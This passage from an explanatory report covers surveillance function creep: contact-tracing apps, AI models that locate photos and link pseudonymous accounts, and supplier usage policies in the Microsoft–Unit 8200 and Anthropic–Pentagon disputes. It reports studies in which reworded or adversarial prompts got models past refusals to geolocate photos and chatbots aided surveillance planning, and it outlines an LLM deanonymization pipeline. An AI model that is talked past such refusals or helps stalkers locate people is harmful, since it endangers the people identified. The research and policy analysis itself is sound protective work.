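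The bigger drawback was for health officials, who could not see who had been exposed or where an outbreak had started, and could not phone people who ignored an alert. Singapore considered the system in 2020 and rejected it as less effective for its contact tracers. But the system did achieve its main purpose of reducing infections. Researchers led by Chris Wymant estimated that the exposure notification app in England and Wales prevented between about 284,000 and 594,000 infections in its first three months, when about 28 percent of people used it regularly.

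### How the protections compare

| System | Protection at launch | Known police use | Data at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether (Singapore) | Ministers' assurances | One murder inquiry | Government reported deletion, except in the murder case |
| Luca (Germany) | Federal ban on other uses, plus encryption | One inquiry, 48 people | Collection stopped and the state cancelled its contract |
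| SafeWA (Western Australia) | Premier's assurance | Three releases, over 2,400 people | Most deleted after 28 days; some case records kept |
| COVIDSafe (Australia) | Overriding order, then a criminal statute | None known | Regulator confirmed deletion |
| Exposure notification (many countries) | No central contact list | None known | Codes expired on each phone after about two weeks |

The assurances failed in Singapore and Western Australia because police in both places had a general power to demand data, and a minister's statement did not limit it. The assurances could fail without anyone acting in bad faith. A government that wants to keep police from getting the data has to pass a law that overrides that power. Both governments did so within weeks of the news, but they could have done it before launch, as the Australian federal government did.

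The Mainz case shows that a ban can also fail when officials don't know about it or read an exception into it. Germany's rule still gave Kugelmann clear grounds to object, and it led prosecutors to discard evidence in one case. COVIDSafe's statute added a prison term and regular inspections, which would give a health official more reason not to fake an infection.

But COVIDSafe's law was never tested much, because a proximity app that few people kept running was of little use to police. Information Age's *$10m COVIDSafe app pings just 779 cases* described how little the app had achieved by mid-2021. When the health minister, Mark Butler, shut it down the next year, he said it had found only two infections that human contact tracers had missed. SafeWA, by contrast, could supply the names of more than a thousand people at a murder scene. If COVIDSafe had held data like that, police might have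 pressed for an exception to its law, and Parliament might have granted one.

The known cases are also few. An auditor's questions revealed the police access in Western Australia, and a question in Parliament revealed it in Singapore. Police elsewhere may have used contact data without anyone finding out. Most of the systems lasted only a year or two, so governments faced little of the gradual pressure that weakened Sweden's surveillance safeguards over more than a decade.

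## General-purpose models that locate photos and identify people

Each system in the earlier cases had a specific purpose, such as watching a front door or tracing infections. A general-purpose AI model instead performs many tasks on request. A chatbot that translates menus can also work out where a stranger took a photo.

Function creep is hard to define for a general-purpose model. Koops's definition compares a change with a system's proper activity, and almost any answer could count as a chatbot's proper activity. The closest thing to a stated purpose is the supplier's usage policy, which leaves open every use it doesn't forbid. Using a chatbot for surveillance also takes less preparation. Ring would need new recognition software before Search Party could look for people, and Meta had to put code on phones, where WIRED found it. A chatbot may need only a new request, and often the only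 record of that use is in the supplier's logs.

### Where the abilities came from

These abilities grew out of decades of research in computer vision, the field concerned with extracting information from pictures and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers published at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

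A team of six read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. They found that 90 percent described technology that could extract data about people, and 68 percent concerned human bodies or body parts such as faces. Only 1 percent dealt solely with something other than people.

For the full collection, the researchers searched the patents for words that indicate surveillance. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited in a surveillance patent rose from 50 percent for papers from the 1990s to 79 percent for papers from the 2010s. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840, partly because patents cited far more computer vision papers overall. These figures come from the 2023 version of the study; Nature published a later version in 2025.

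The study defines surveillance very broadly, as gathering, extracting or attending to any data that someone could connect to other people. Software that brakes a car for a pedestrian would arguably qualify. The word search may also count patents that mention surveillance only as one of many possible uses, and inventors have reason to claim as many as they can. A citation doesn't show that the invention depended on the paper or that anyone built it. The 79 percent therefore measures how often surveillance appears in the patents that cite this research, and is much weaker evidence of how much of the research was used to watch people.

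The word search could also miss cases, because computer vision papers often classify people as "objects". Kalluri and colleagues describe a paper on classifying objects whose text never mentions humans, although small print in one figure lists "person" among the classes. This practice may matter more for function creep than the exact percentages, because software that recognizes objects in general can often recognize people too, without anyone deciding to add that ability.

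Most of these papers described software for a particular task. Newer vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that accept images as well as text, learned many of the same abilities from huge collections of pictures and writing. Some can work out where a photo was taken without being trained specifically to do so.

### How a model locates a photo

Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, give an example from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

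1. The model read words on signs, such as "KELUAR", which suggested Indonesia or Malaysia.
2. It combined the place name "GAMBIR", a railway company's logo and a monument in the distance, and concluded that the photo came from near Gambir Station in Jakarta.
3. It compared the scene with Google's maps and street images to refine the coordinates.

Few photos include the name of a station, but weaker clues can together reveal a location. In the street scenes that Zhang and Cheng tested, Gemini used building style as a clue 97 percent of the time. Stations, bus stops and written text led to the most accurate answers.

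Phones can store coordinates in a photo file, and some people remove them before posting, but the picture itself can still contain clues to where it was taken. Clearview's face search can find only people whose photos are in its gallery, whereas a general-purpose model can work out where a photo was taken without an earlier picture of the person in it.

### How accurate the models are

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, August 2025) covers 25 models and four photo collections. On images chosen to resemble social media posts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61 percent within 1 kilometer of the correct location. Roughly 85 percent of the images in that collection contained text, which probably helped. On street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6 percent within 100 kilometers.

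*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DoxBench, a test built from photos meant to resemble those a stalker might have. The researchers took the 500 photos with iPhones in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. They compared 13 models with 268 people who had little experience of locating photos. An answer counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 meters), the distance California's privacy law uses to define precise location. With one guess per photo, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a precise answer for 20 percent of the photos, compared with 6 percent for the people. The models did worse on photos of homes than on photos of people in public places.

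Two studies from November 2026 tested newer models. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used photos from the sharing site Flickr, and *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) measured how well a model could locate photos before and after editing.

| Test | Date | Photos | Best model reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Cheng | June 2025 | 300 street panoramas from large cities | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% within 1 km |
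| Grainge and colleagues | August 2025 | Images resembling social media posts | GPT-4.1 | 61% within 1 km |
| Grainge and colleagues | August 2025 | 500 street views from around the world | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% within 100 km |
| Luo and colleagues | 2025 | 500 photos from California | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% within 564 m |
| Jiang and colleagues | November 2026 | 4,536 Flickr photos | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% within 1 km |
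| Jin and colleagues | November 2026 | Photos before privacy editing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% within 500 m |

The choice of photos affects these results at least as much as the choice of model, so the table doesn't show that models got worse between 2025 and 2026. It is fairer to compare results on Flickr photos. In 2025, GPT-4.1 placed 19 percent of one Flickr set within 1 kilometer. On their own Flickr set, Jiang and colleagues measured 24 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures suggest modest progress at most, though the two sets contain different photos and Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line of models.

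Average error also obscures how much accuracy varies from photo to photo. In Zhang and Cheng's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within a kilometer about half the time, but its average error was 141 kilometers. A user who gets a confident answer may have no easy way to tell whether it is accurate or far off.

Search tools help with the harder photos. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEO-Detective*, built an agent that can search the web for similar pictures, and it answered "unknown" less than half as often as the model alone. Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, cite a DoxBench result in which OpenAI's o3 model, with web search and image zooming, located photos of people at private homes across the United States with a median error of 1.09 kilometers.

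Jiang and colleagues also found that the usual tests overstate the accuracy of software built specifically for locating photos. Such software learns from, or searches, a large collection of photos with known locations. In four of the five tests they audited, most test photos came from people who had other photos in that collection, so the software could get the place right by recognizing the photographer's camera, habits and usual region. When they removed those photographers' pictures, the share of photos that GeoRanker, a leading system, placed within 1 kilometer of the correct location fell from 25 percent to 12 percent, below both general-purpose models.

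Although this shortcut is a flaw in a test, it could help an investigator. Someone who already has a target's old vacation photos, with their locations, would find it easier to locate new ones.

### Linking pseudonymous accounts to names

Language models can also identify people from what they write. In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, reported a test on 987 people who had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers stripped names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts. They then tried to find each person's account again among about 89,000:

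1. A language model summarized what each account revealed about its owner, such as jobs and interests.
2. Software converted each summary into a list of numbers, much as face recognition does with a face, and picked the 100 accounts most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A second model chose the likeliest account or none.
4. A stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score. If the score was too low, the system made no guess.

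The system found 55 percent of the people it could have found (its recall), and 90 percent of its guesses were right (its precision). In a search for 100 people, for example, it would name an account for about 61 and be right about 55. An older matching method that didn't use language models had a recall of 0.1 percent at the same precision.

These people had publicly linked their accounts, so they were probably less careful than someone trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that real pseudonymous users would be harder to find. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to real searches.

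Everyone the system looked for in this test had an account in the pool, but a real searcher would often look for people who don't. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 people have an account there, and that the system wrongly names an account for 6 in every 100 people, whether or not they have one. It would make 55 correct guesses and 60 wrong ones, so its precision would fall to 48 percent. A searcher could accept only guesses made with more confidence. In the test, the system still found 45 percent of the people when 99 percent of its guesses were right.

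The researchers also built an agent that searched the web by itself and cost $1 to $4 per person. It correctly named 67 percent of 338 Hacker News users. They also tried it on interviews about AI in research, which Anthropic had partly redacted and published. It appears to have identified nine of 33 scientists, though nobody could fully verify the matches.

The interviews are a good example of function creep. The scientists had agreed to talk about how they use AI in their work. Anthropic did not repurpose the transcripts, but outsiders could, using tools that anyone can buy. Lermen and colleagues stress that a skilled investigator could already have used the same clues, but would have needed hours for each person. Pseudonymous users had been relying on that effort to protect them.

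### Asking a chatbot to plan surveillance

A chatbot can also help someone design a surveillance system. In an October 2026 case study, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent tested 110 surveillance-related requests on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests written in plain language and 40 of the 55 worded in ways meant to get around its safeguards. Of those 40 answers, 35 neither mentioned a legal or ethical concern nor suggested a less intrusive alternative.

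ChatGPT helped with 12 of 15 requests about physical infrastructure such as camera networks, but only 8 of 18 about disinformation and censorship. Hussain and Vincent suggest that many surveillance requests pass because they look like ordinary technical work. Some are ordinary work, since security contractors routinely design camera networks.

The study does not show how often ChatGPT helps real users with surveillance, because Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to explore what it would produce. The plain and adversarial requests also asked for different things, so the gap between 33 and 40 is weak evidence of how much the wording mattered. One person judged the answers, though two AI models mostly agreed with those judgments. The researchers did not compare the answers with what a web search would find, and a skilled engineer might gain little from them. Someone with less skill is probably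 the greater worry, because a chatbot can gather scattered information for them and answer their follow-up questions.

### The same question from a rescuer and a stalker

People have many good reasons to locate a photo. Grainge and colleagues mention disaster response, navigation and geography teaching. If someone stranded by a flood posts a picture of their street, rescuers might be able to use a model to find them. Journalists locate photos to check them, because a picture that supposedly shows yesterday's air strike may come from a different city or an earlier war. Hussain and Vincent note that journalists also build profiles of people from public sources, and that investigators have used face recognition to identify dead soldiers and document war crimes.

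A rescuer and a stalker can upload the same photo and ask the same question. The supplier could ask for a reason, but a stalker could make one up, just as a police officer can enter a false reason when searching Flock. Refusing every such request would fail rescuers and journalists, while allowing them all would help stalkers.

### How well refusals work

Developers have been strictest about faces. When OpenAI added image input to ChatGPT in 2023, it trained the model to refuse to identify people from photos. In published instructions from 2024, Anthropic told its chatbot, Claude, to respond as if it were "completely face blind".

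Such a rule is valuable because it keeps a popular chatbot from becoming a face search engine, but it covers only one way of identifying someone. A photo can also reveal who someone is through a name badge or the view from a window. Aufschläger and colleagues cite research in which models inferred private attributes with up to 76 percent accuracy from images that showed no people. Someone who wants a face search can still use PimEyes, as the I-XRAY students did.

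Developers have been less consistent about location. Luo and colleagues recorded how often each model gave an address they could check. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one for 85 percent of the photos and GPT-4.1 for 83 percent, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so for only 24 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o for 13 percent. These rates don't separate refusals from answers in the wrong format, but they show that a company can release a capable model that seldom gives such an address.

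A model's reluctance to locate a photo is easy to overcome. When Luo and colleagues reworded their request, GPT-4o gave addresses for about three-quarters of the photos it had not answered before, though its answers were precise for only 12 percent of those photos. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that adversarial prompts raised the response rate to 100 percent. Refusals probably won't stop a stalker who keeps trying, though they may stop a curious user who asks once.

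### Protecting the photo instead

People can also make their photos harder to locate before they post them. The simplest method that Zhang and colleagues tested was a visible notice on the picture prohibiting geolocation. Both the models and the agent declined to answer. This works only if developers have trained their models to follow such notices and nobody crops it out of the picture.

People can make a photo harder to locate by editing it, without the supplier's cooperation. Jin and colleagues built a tool that finds the location clues in a photo, lets the user choose which ones to remove, and fills the gaps with generated imagery. With the tool, the share of photos that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed within 500 meters of their true location fell from 40 percent to 15 percent. Wang and colleagues instead made subtle changes meant to mislead models without spoiling the picture. With these changes,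 the share placed within 1 kilometer fell below 5 percent on commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Subtle changes to a photo may not work against models released years later, when the photo could still be online. Removing the clues should protect people for longer, but it makes the photo less useful as evidence of what happened in a place. Neither method helps with pictures people have already posted, and a bystander in someone else's photo can't edit it.

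### Account bans and threat reports

Suppliers can also search their logs for misuse and close the accounts responsible. In February 2025, OpenAI published a threat report about an operation it called "Peer Review". Hussain and Vincent recount that OpenAI had banned accounts it attributed to China. The users had been using ChatGPT to debug code for a tool meant to find human rights demonstrations on social media and pass the results to Chinese authorities, and to write sales pitches for the tool.

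The report is good evidence that a supplier can recognize a surveillance project from its customers' requests. It also warned the public about a tool that might otherwise have stayed secret. But OpenAI banned the users only after ChatGPT had helped them, and they could open new accounts or go to another supplier. OpenAI published little about whether automatic filters had caught the project. Outsiders can't tell how well this safeguard works without knowing how many such projects go unnoticed. Government customers may also have negotiated their own terms, which don't appear in ordinary usage policies.

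According to OpenAI's report, the monitoring tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets people download. OpenAI could stop helping with the code but could not switch the tool off. Downloadable models can also locate photos. The best one that Grainge and colleagues tested, the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, placed 36 percent of the social-media-like images within 1 kilometer of their true location.

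When Google moved Location History onto phones, it protected users from searches of a central database. People who run a general-purpose model on their own computers also keep their requests private, but this means no company can refuse a stalker's requests or close the stalker's account.

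## Contracts that forbid mass surveillance

A company that runs its product on its own computers can still cut off customers who break its usage policy. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit that was reportedly storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Five months later Anthropic refused to drop a ban on mass surveillance of Americans from its terms for the U.S. Department of Defense, and the government blacklisted the company. Both suppliers sell general-purpose products, so the terms of sale were almost the only statement of which uses were prohibited.

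### Unit 8200's recordings on Azure

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the Israeli army's Unit 8200 was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Unit 8200 is the army's equivalent of the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA). The reporters had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked Microsoft documents.

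+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects on its own servers, and the calls of millions of people on Azure. Sources described the project's goal as "a million calls an hour". The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate, customized area of Azure.

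By July 2025 the Israeli military was storing 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough space for about 200 million hours of audio. The documents did not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, and dozens of other army units also bought cloud services from Microsoft, so the total does not measure recorded calls.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the army had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good enough reason, it looked for one in the recordings. An archive of only suspects' calls would be little help with that, since the person may not have been a suspect when they made the call.

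### Why Microsoft had not noticed

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In 2025, after employees protested, the company reviewed its work for Israel's defense ministry with help from an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) reported that the reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in clouds run by other companies.

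The recordings, however, were on Microsoft's servers. The company did not find them there because it had promised not to open customers' files in this type of investigation. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees about the second review in a message published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers had again not opened the ministry's files and had worked from financial statements, internal messages and other business records. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its promise.

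Hospitals and banks rely on the same promise, and a cloud company that read its customers' files to look for surveillance would be conducting surveillance itself. But Microsoft could have become suspicious without opening a file. One intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. If the source is right, investigators in the first review either missed the employees who had guessed or did not get them to say so. Microsoft also had a reason not to ask, because it had estimated internally that the partnership was worth hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

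### What Microsoft disabled and where the data went

On September 25, 2025, Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The company had disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions but kept its cybersecurity work for Israel. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the defense ministry with other products, some for military purposes. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes a letter that rights groups published in October, asking Microsoft to suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies.

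The recordings had probably gone by the time Microsoft acted. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put it in Amazon's cloud. Microsoft made its announcement seven weeks after the article. A faster suspension might have kept the data in place, but Microsoft would have had to cut off a customer's service based on a newspaper report.

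The move also put the data out of reach of European courts. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law.

Microsoft's terms therefore cost Unit 8200 a supplier, and perhaps some money and time, but apparently not its archive.

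### Anthropic's two exclusions

The public knows Anthropic's model Claude mainly as a chatbot. American defense and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon has had versions called Claude Gov, made for national security work, since March 2025.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

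That fall, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

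Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from certain government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26 and said that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

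### The argument over purchased data

A ban on mass surveillance conflicts with "all lawful uses" only if some mass surveillance is lawful. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the department had no interest in using AI for it. If so, the ban was unnecessary.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, disagreed about the law, writing that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The Supreme Court's later ruling on location data did not clearly prohibit such purchases. Amodei argued that human analysts could never read the records of millions of people, but an AI model could combine scattered, individually harmless records into a picture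 of each person's life.

This could happen without any agency collecting new data. The purchases and the legal category would stay the same, as happened with phone metadata in Sweden. In the negotiations, Amodei also gave a technical reason for the exclusion, saying that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Amodei said the Pentagon had once sent contract language that seemed to accept his terms, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*. But the draft contained exceptions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". Such an exception lets the customer decide when the limit applies, much as federal agencies define their own "routine uses" under the Privacy Act.

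### The Pentagon's case

The government's main argument, as Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote, was that military authority belonged to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

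The Pentagon also said that Anthropic's approach would not work in practice. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. He was also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

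Requiring a vendor to approve each military use of a general-purpose model would be impractical. An officer should not have to phone the vendor for permission in the middle of an attack, and the model has too many military uses for anyone to negotiate each one. These objections have less force against two fixed exclusions that the Pentagon had already worked under for about two years.

The argument from democracy is stronger, but elected lawmakers have not made a clear choice about purchased data. A 2024 bill to restrict such purchases passed the House but never passed the Senate. "All lawful uses" therefore includes practices that Congress may have failed to address. A company is a poor substitute for a legislature, because it can drop a rule as freely as it adopted one. Still, Anthropic did not take a decision away from the government when it declined to sell a product for one purpose,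 because the government could buy from someone else. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI on the day Hegseth's deadline expired.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Pentagon's formal designation followed in early March and relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge separately. On March 9 it filed one case in a California court and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

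On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor but could not impose sweeping penalties for criticism. The evidence included a March 4 email in which Michael told Amodei, "I think we are very close here," about the contract. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before.

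Lin also said that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Its usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had run Claude on bulk records of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a journalist, as Microsoft did.

The Washington court, by contrast, upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one, under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It had refused to suspend the designation in April, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the 2018 act covers the risk that any person will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that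 this risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. A supplier could limit a model this way without touching the customer's copy, although the record in California showed that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The judges worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). They also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

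The two courts interpreted different statutes, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the one in her case. But Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals majority concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 act dealt with deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument. Their concern seems justified, because on the majority's reading a supplier that writes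 a clear limit and can enforce it looks more like a security risk than one whose limits have no practical effect.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. These cases give the prediction some support, but they are a small sample.

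For now, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems.

### OpenAI's contract before and after its revision

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon contract on February 28, 2026, and added new language on March 2 after a public backlash. Both versions are in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

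The original contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". In intelligence work, the Pentagon had to handle "private information" in line with a list of existing laws and directives, and it could not use the models for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this left open the use of location, web browsing and financial data that the government bought from brokers.

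The revision prohibits the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The prohibition explicitly covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records covering an American city and asks a model to work out where each phone's owner lives, works and worships. The table compares this request with a second one on the same data, in which the office is looking for a foreign agent and the model also profiles Americans whose phones were often near his.

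| Text | Profiling the whole city | Profiling Americans near a foreign agent |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses" alone | Allowed if the purchase and analysis are legal | Allowed on the same condition |
| OpenAI's original wording | Possibly allowed | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI's revised wording | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Anthropic's exclusion | Forbidden | Unclear |

Under OpenAI's original wording, the Pentagon could argue that purchased records are not private information, in which case profiling the whole city would only have to be lawful. Even if the records do count as private, it could argue that a project with a defined target area and some internal rules is not "unconstrained". The revised wording removes both arguments.

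The search for a foreign agent is harder to judge because OpenAI's clause uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that these words could greatly weaken the clause when the government picks up Americans' information incidentally in a large dataset. The Pentagon could say it meant to track only the agent. But once an analyst has asked for profiles of everyone near him, it is difficult to call the profiles of Americans accidental. Anthropic's exclusion is also unclear here, because nobody has said how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass".

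OpenAI's revised wording is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it is not limited to mass surveillance. Using a model to track one American journalist would appear to violate it. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a new agreement.

OpenAI says its contract would hold the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons laws even if Congress or the Pentagon loosened them. The published excerpts support this only weakly, because they give a version date for just one directive, on autonomous weapons, and cite the other laws by name without one. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, and other clauses may settle the point.

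Within days of blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted an explicit limit on purchased data in its deal with OpenAI, a competitor. A Pentagon official told Axios this showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and blamed Anthropic for refusing reasonable discussion. The concession also undercuts the claim that such a limit is unworkable. OpenAI's terms still differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, and its clause on autonomous weapons requires human control only where law or Pentagon policy already requires it.

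### When a usage policy binds

A supplier can enforce a usage policy only if it can tell what the customer is doing. Microsoft could see how much data the Israeli ministry stored but not what was in the files, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. OpenAI, by contrast, runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, with its own automated filters and with security-cleared staff involved, and says it can independently check that the Pentagon respects its limits.

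That is a real improvement over a written promise. But a filter given a list of coordinates may not be able to detect whether the phones belong to Americans or whether the government bought the data. The cleared employees could probably find out by asking, though secrecy rules would limit what they could tell the public or even their colleagues.

The supplier also needs a way to stop prohibited use. Microsoft could turn off specific subscriptions and leave the customer's other services running, which made the decision to act easier. Anthropic could only decline to renew or to supply the next version. OpenAI can terminate its contract if the Pentagon violates it, and its filters could presumably block individual requests sooner.

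Even so, a large customer may go elsewhere. Unit 8200 reportedly had another cloud in mind within days, and the Pentagon had another AI supplier by Anthropic's deadline. A city that cancels its license plate readers has decided to give up the capability, so the cameras there eventually stop recording. But a customer dropped by its supplier still wants the capability and often has the money to replace it. A supplier's refusal would restrain such a customer much more if the other leading suppliers had the same rule or the product had no close substitute.

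The Pentagon could also punish OpenAI. OpenAI's filters give it more power to deny the military a working model than Anthropic ever had, and the appeals court treated that power as a security risk. OpenAI's best protection is that the Pentagon agreed to the filters in advance. If the two sides disagreed about whether a search was "deliberate", OpenAI would have to decide whether to enforce its clause, knowing what had happened to Anthropic. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

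Usage policies are most useful against customers with little leverage, such as the users OpenAI banned in 2025 for debugging a tool to monitor protests. A government will accept a policy only as long as it values the product more than the forbidden use. The Pentagon still got a capable model after Anthropic's refusal, but the refusal drew public attention to purchased data. When OpenAI published its contract, critics were ready to look for a gap in its limits on such data, and OpenAI and the Pentagon closed most of that gap two days later.

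## Rules and designs that hold a perception system to its purpose

A government customer can reject a supplier's usage policy, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's. Laws and local votes can bind that customer without its agreement, and some technical limits work even when nobody is checking.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some uses of AI regardless of what the supplier says the product is for. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists two prohibitions that directly concern face recognition. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that builds or expands a face recognition database through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, which means running a one-to-many search on live video of passersby.

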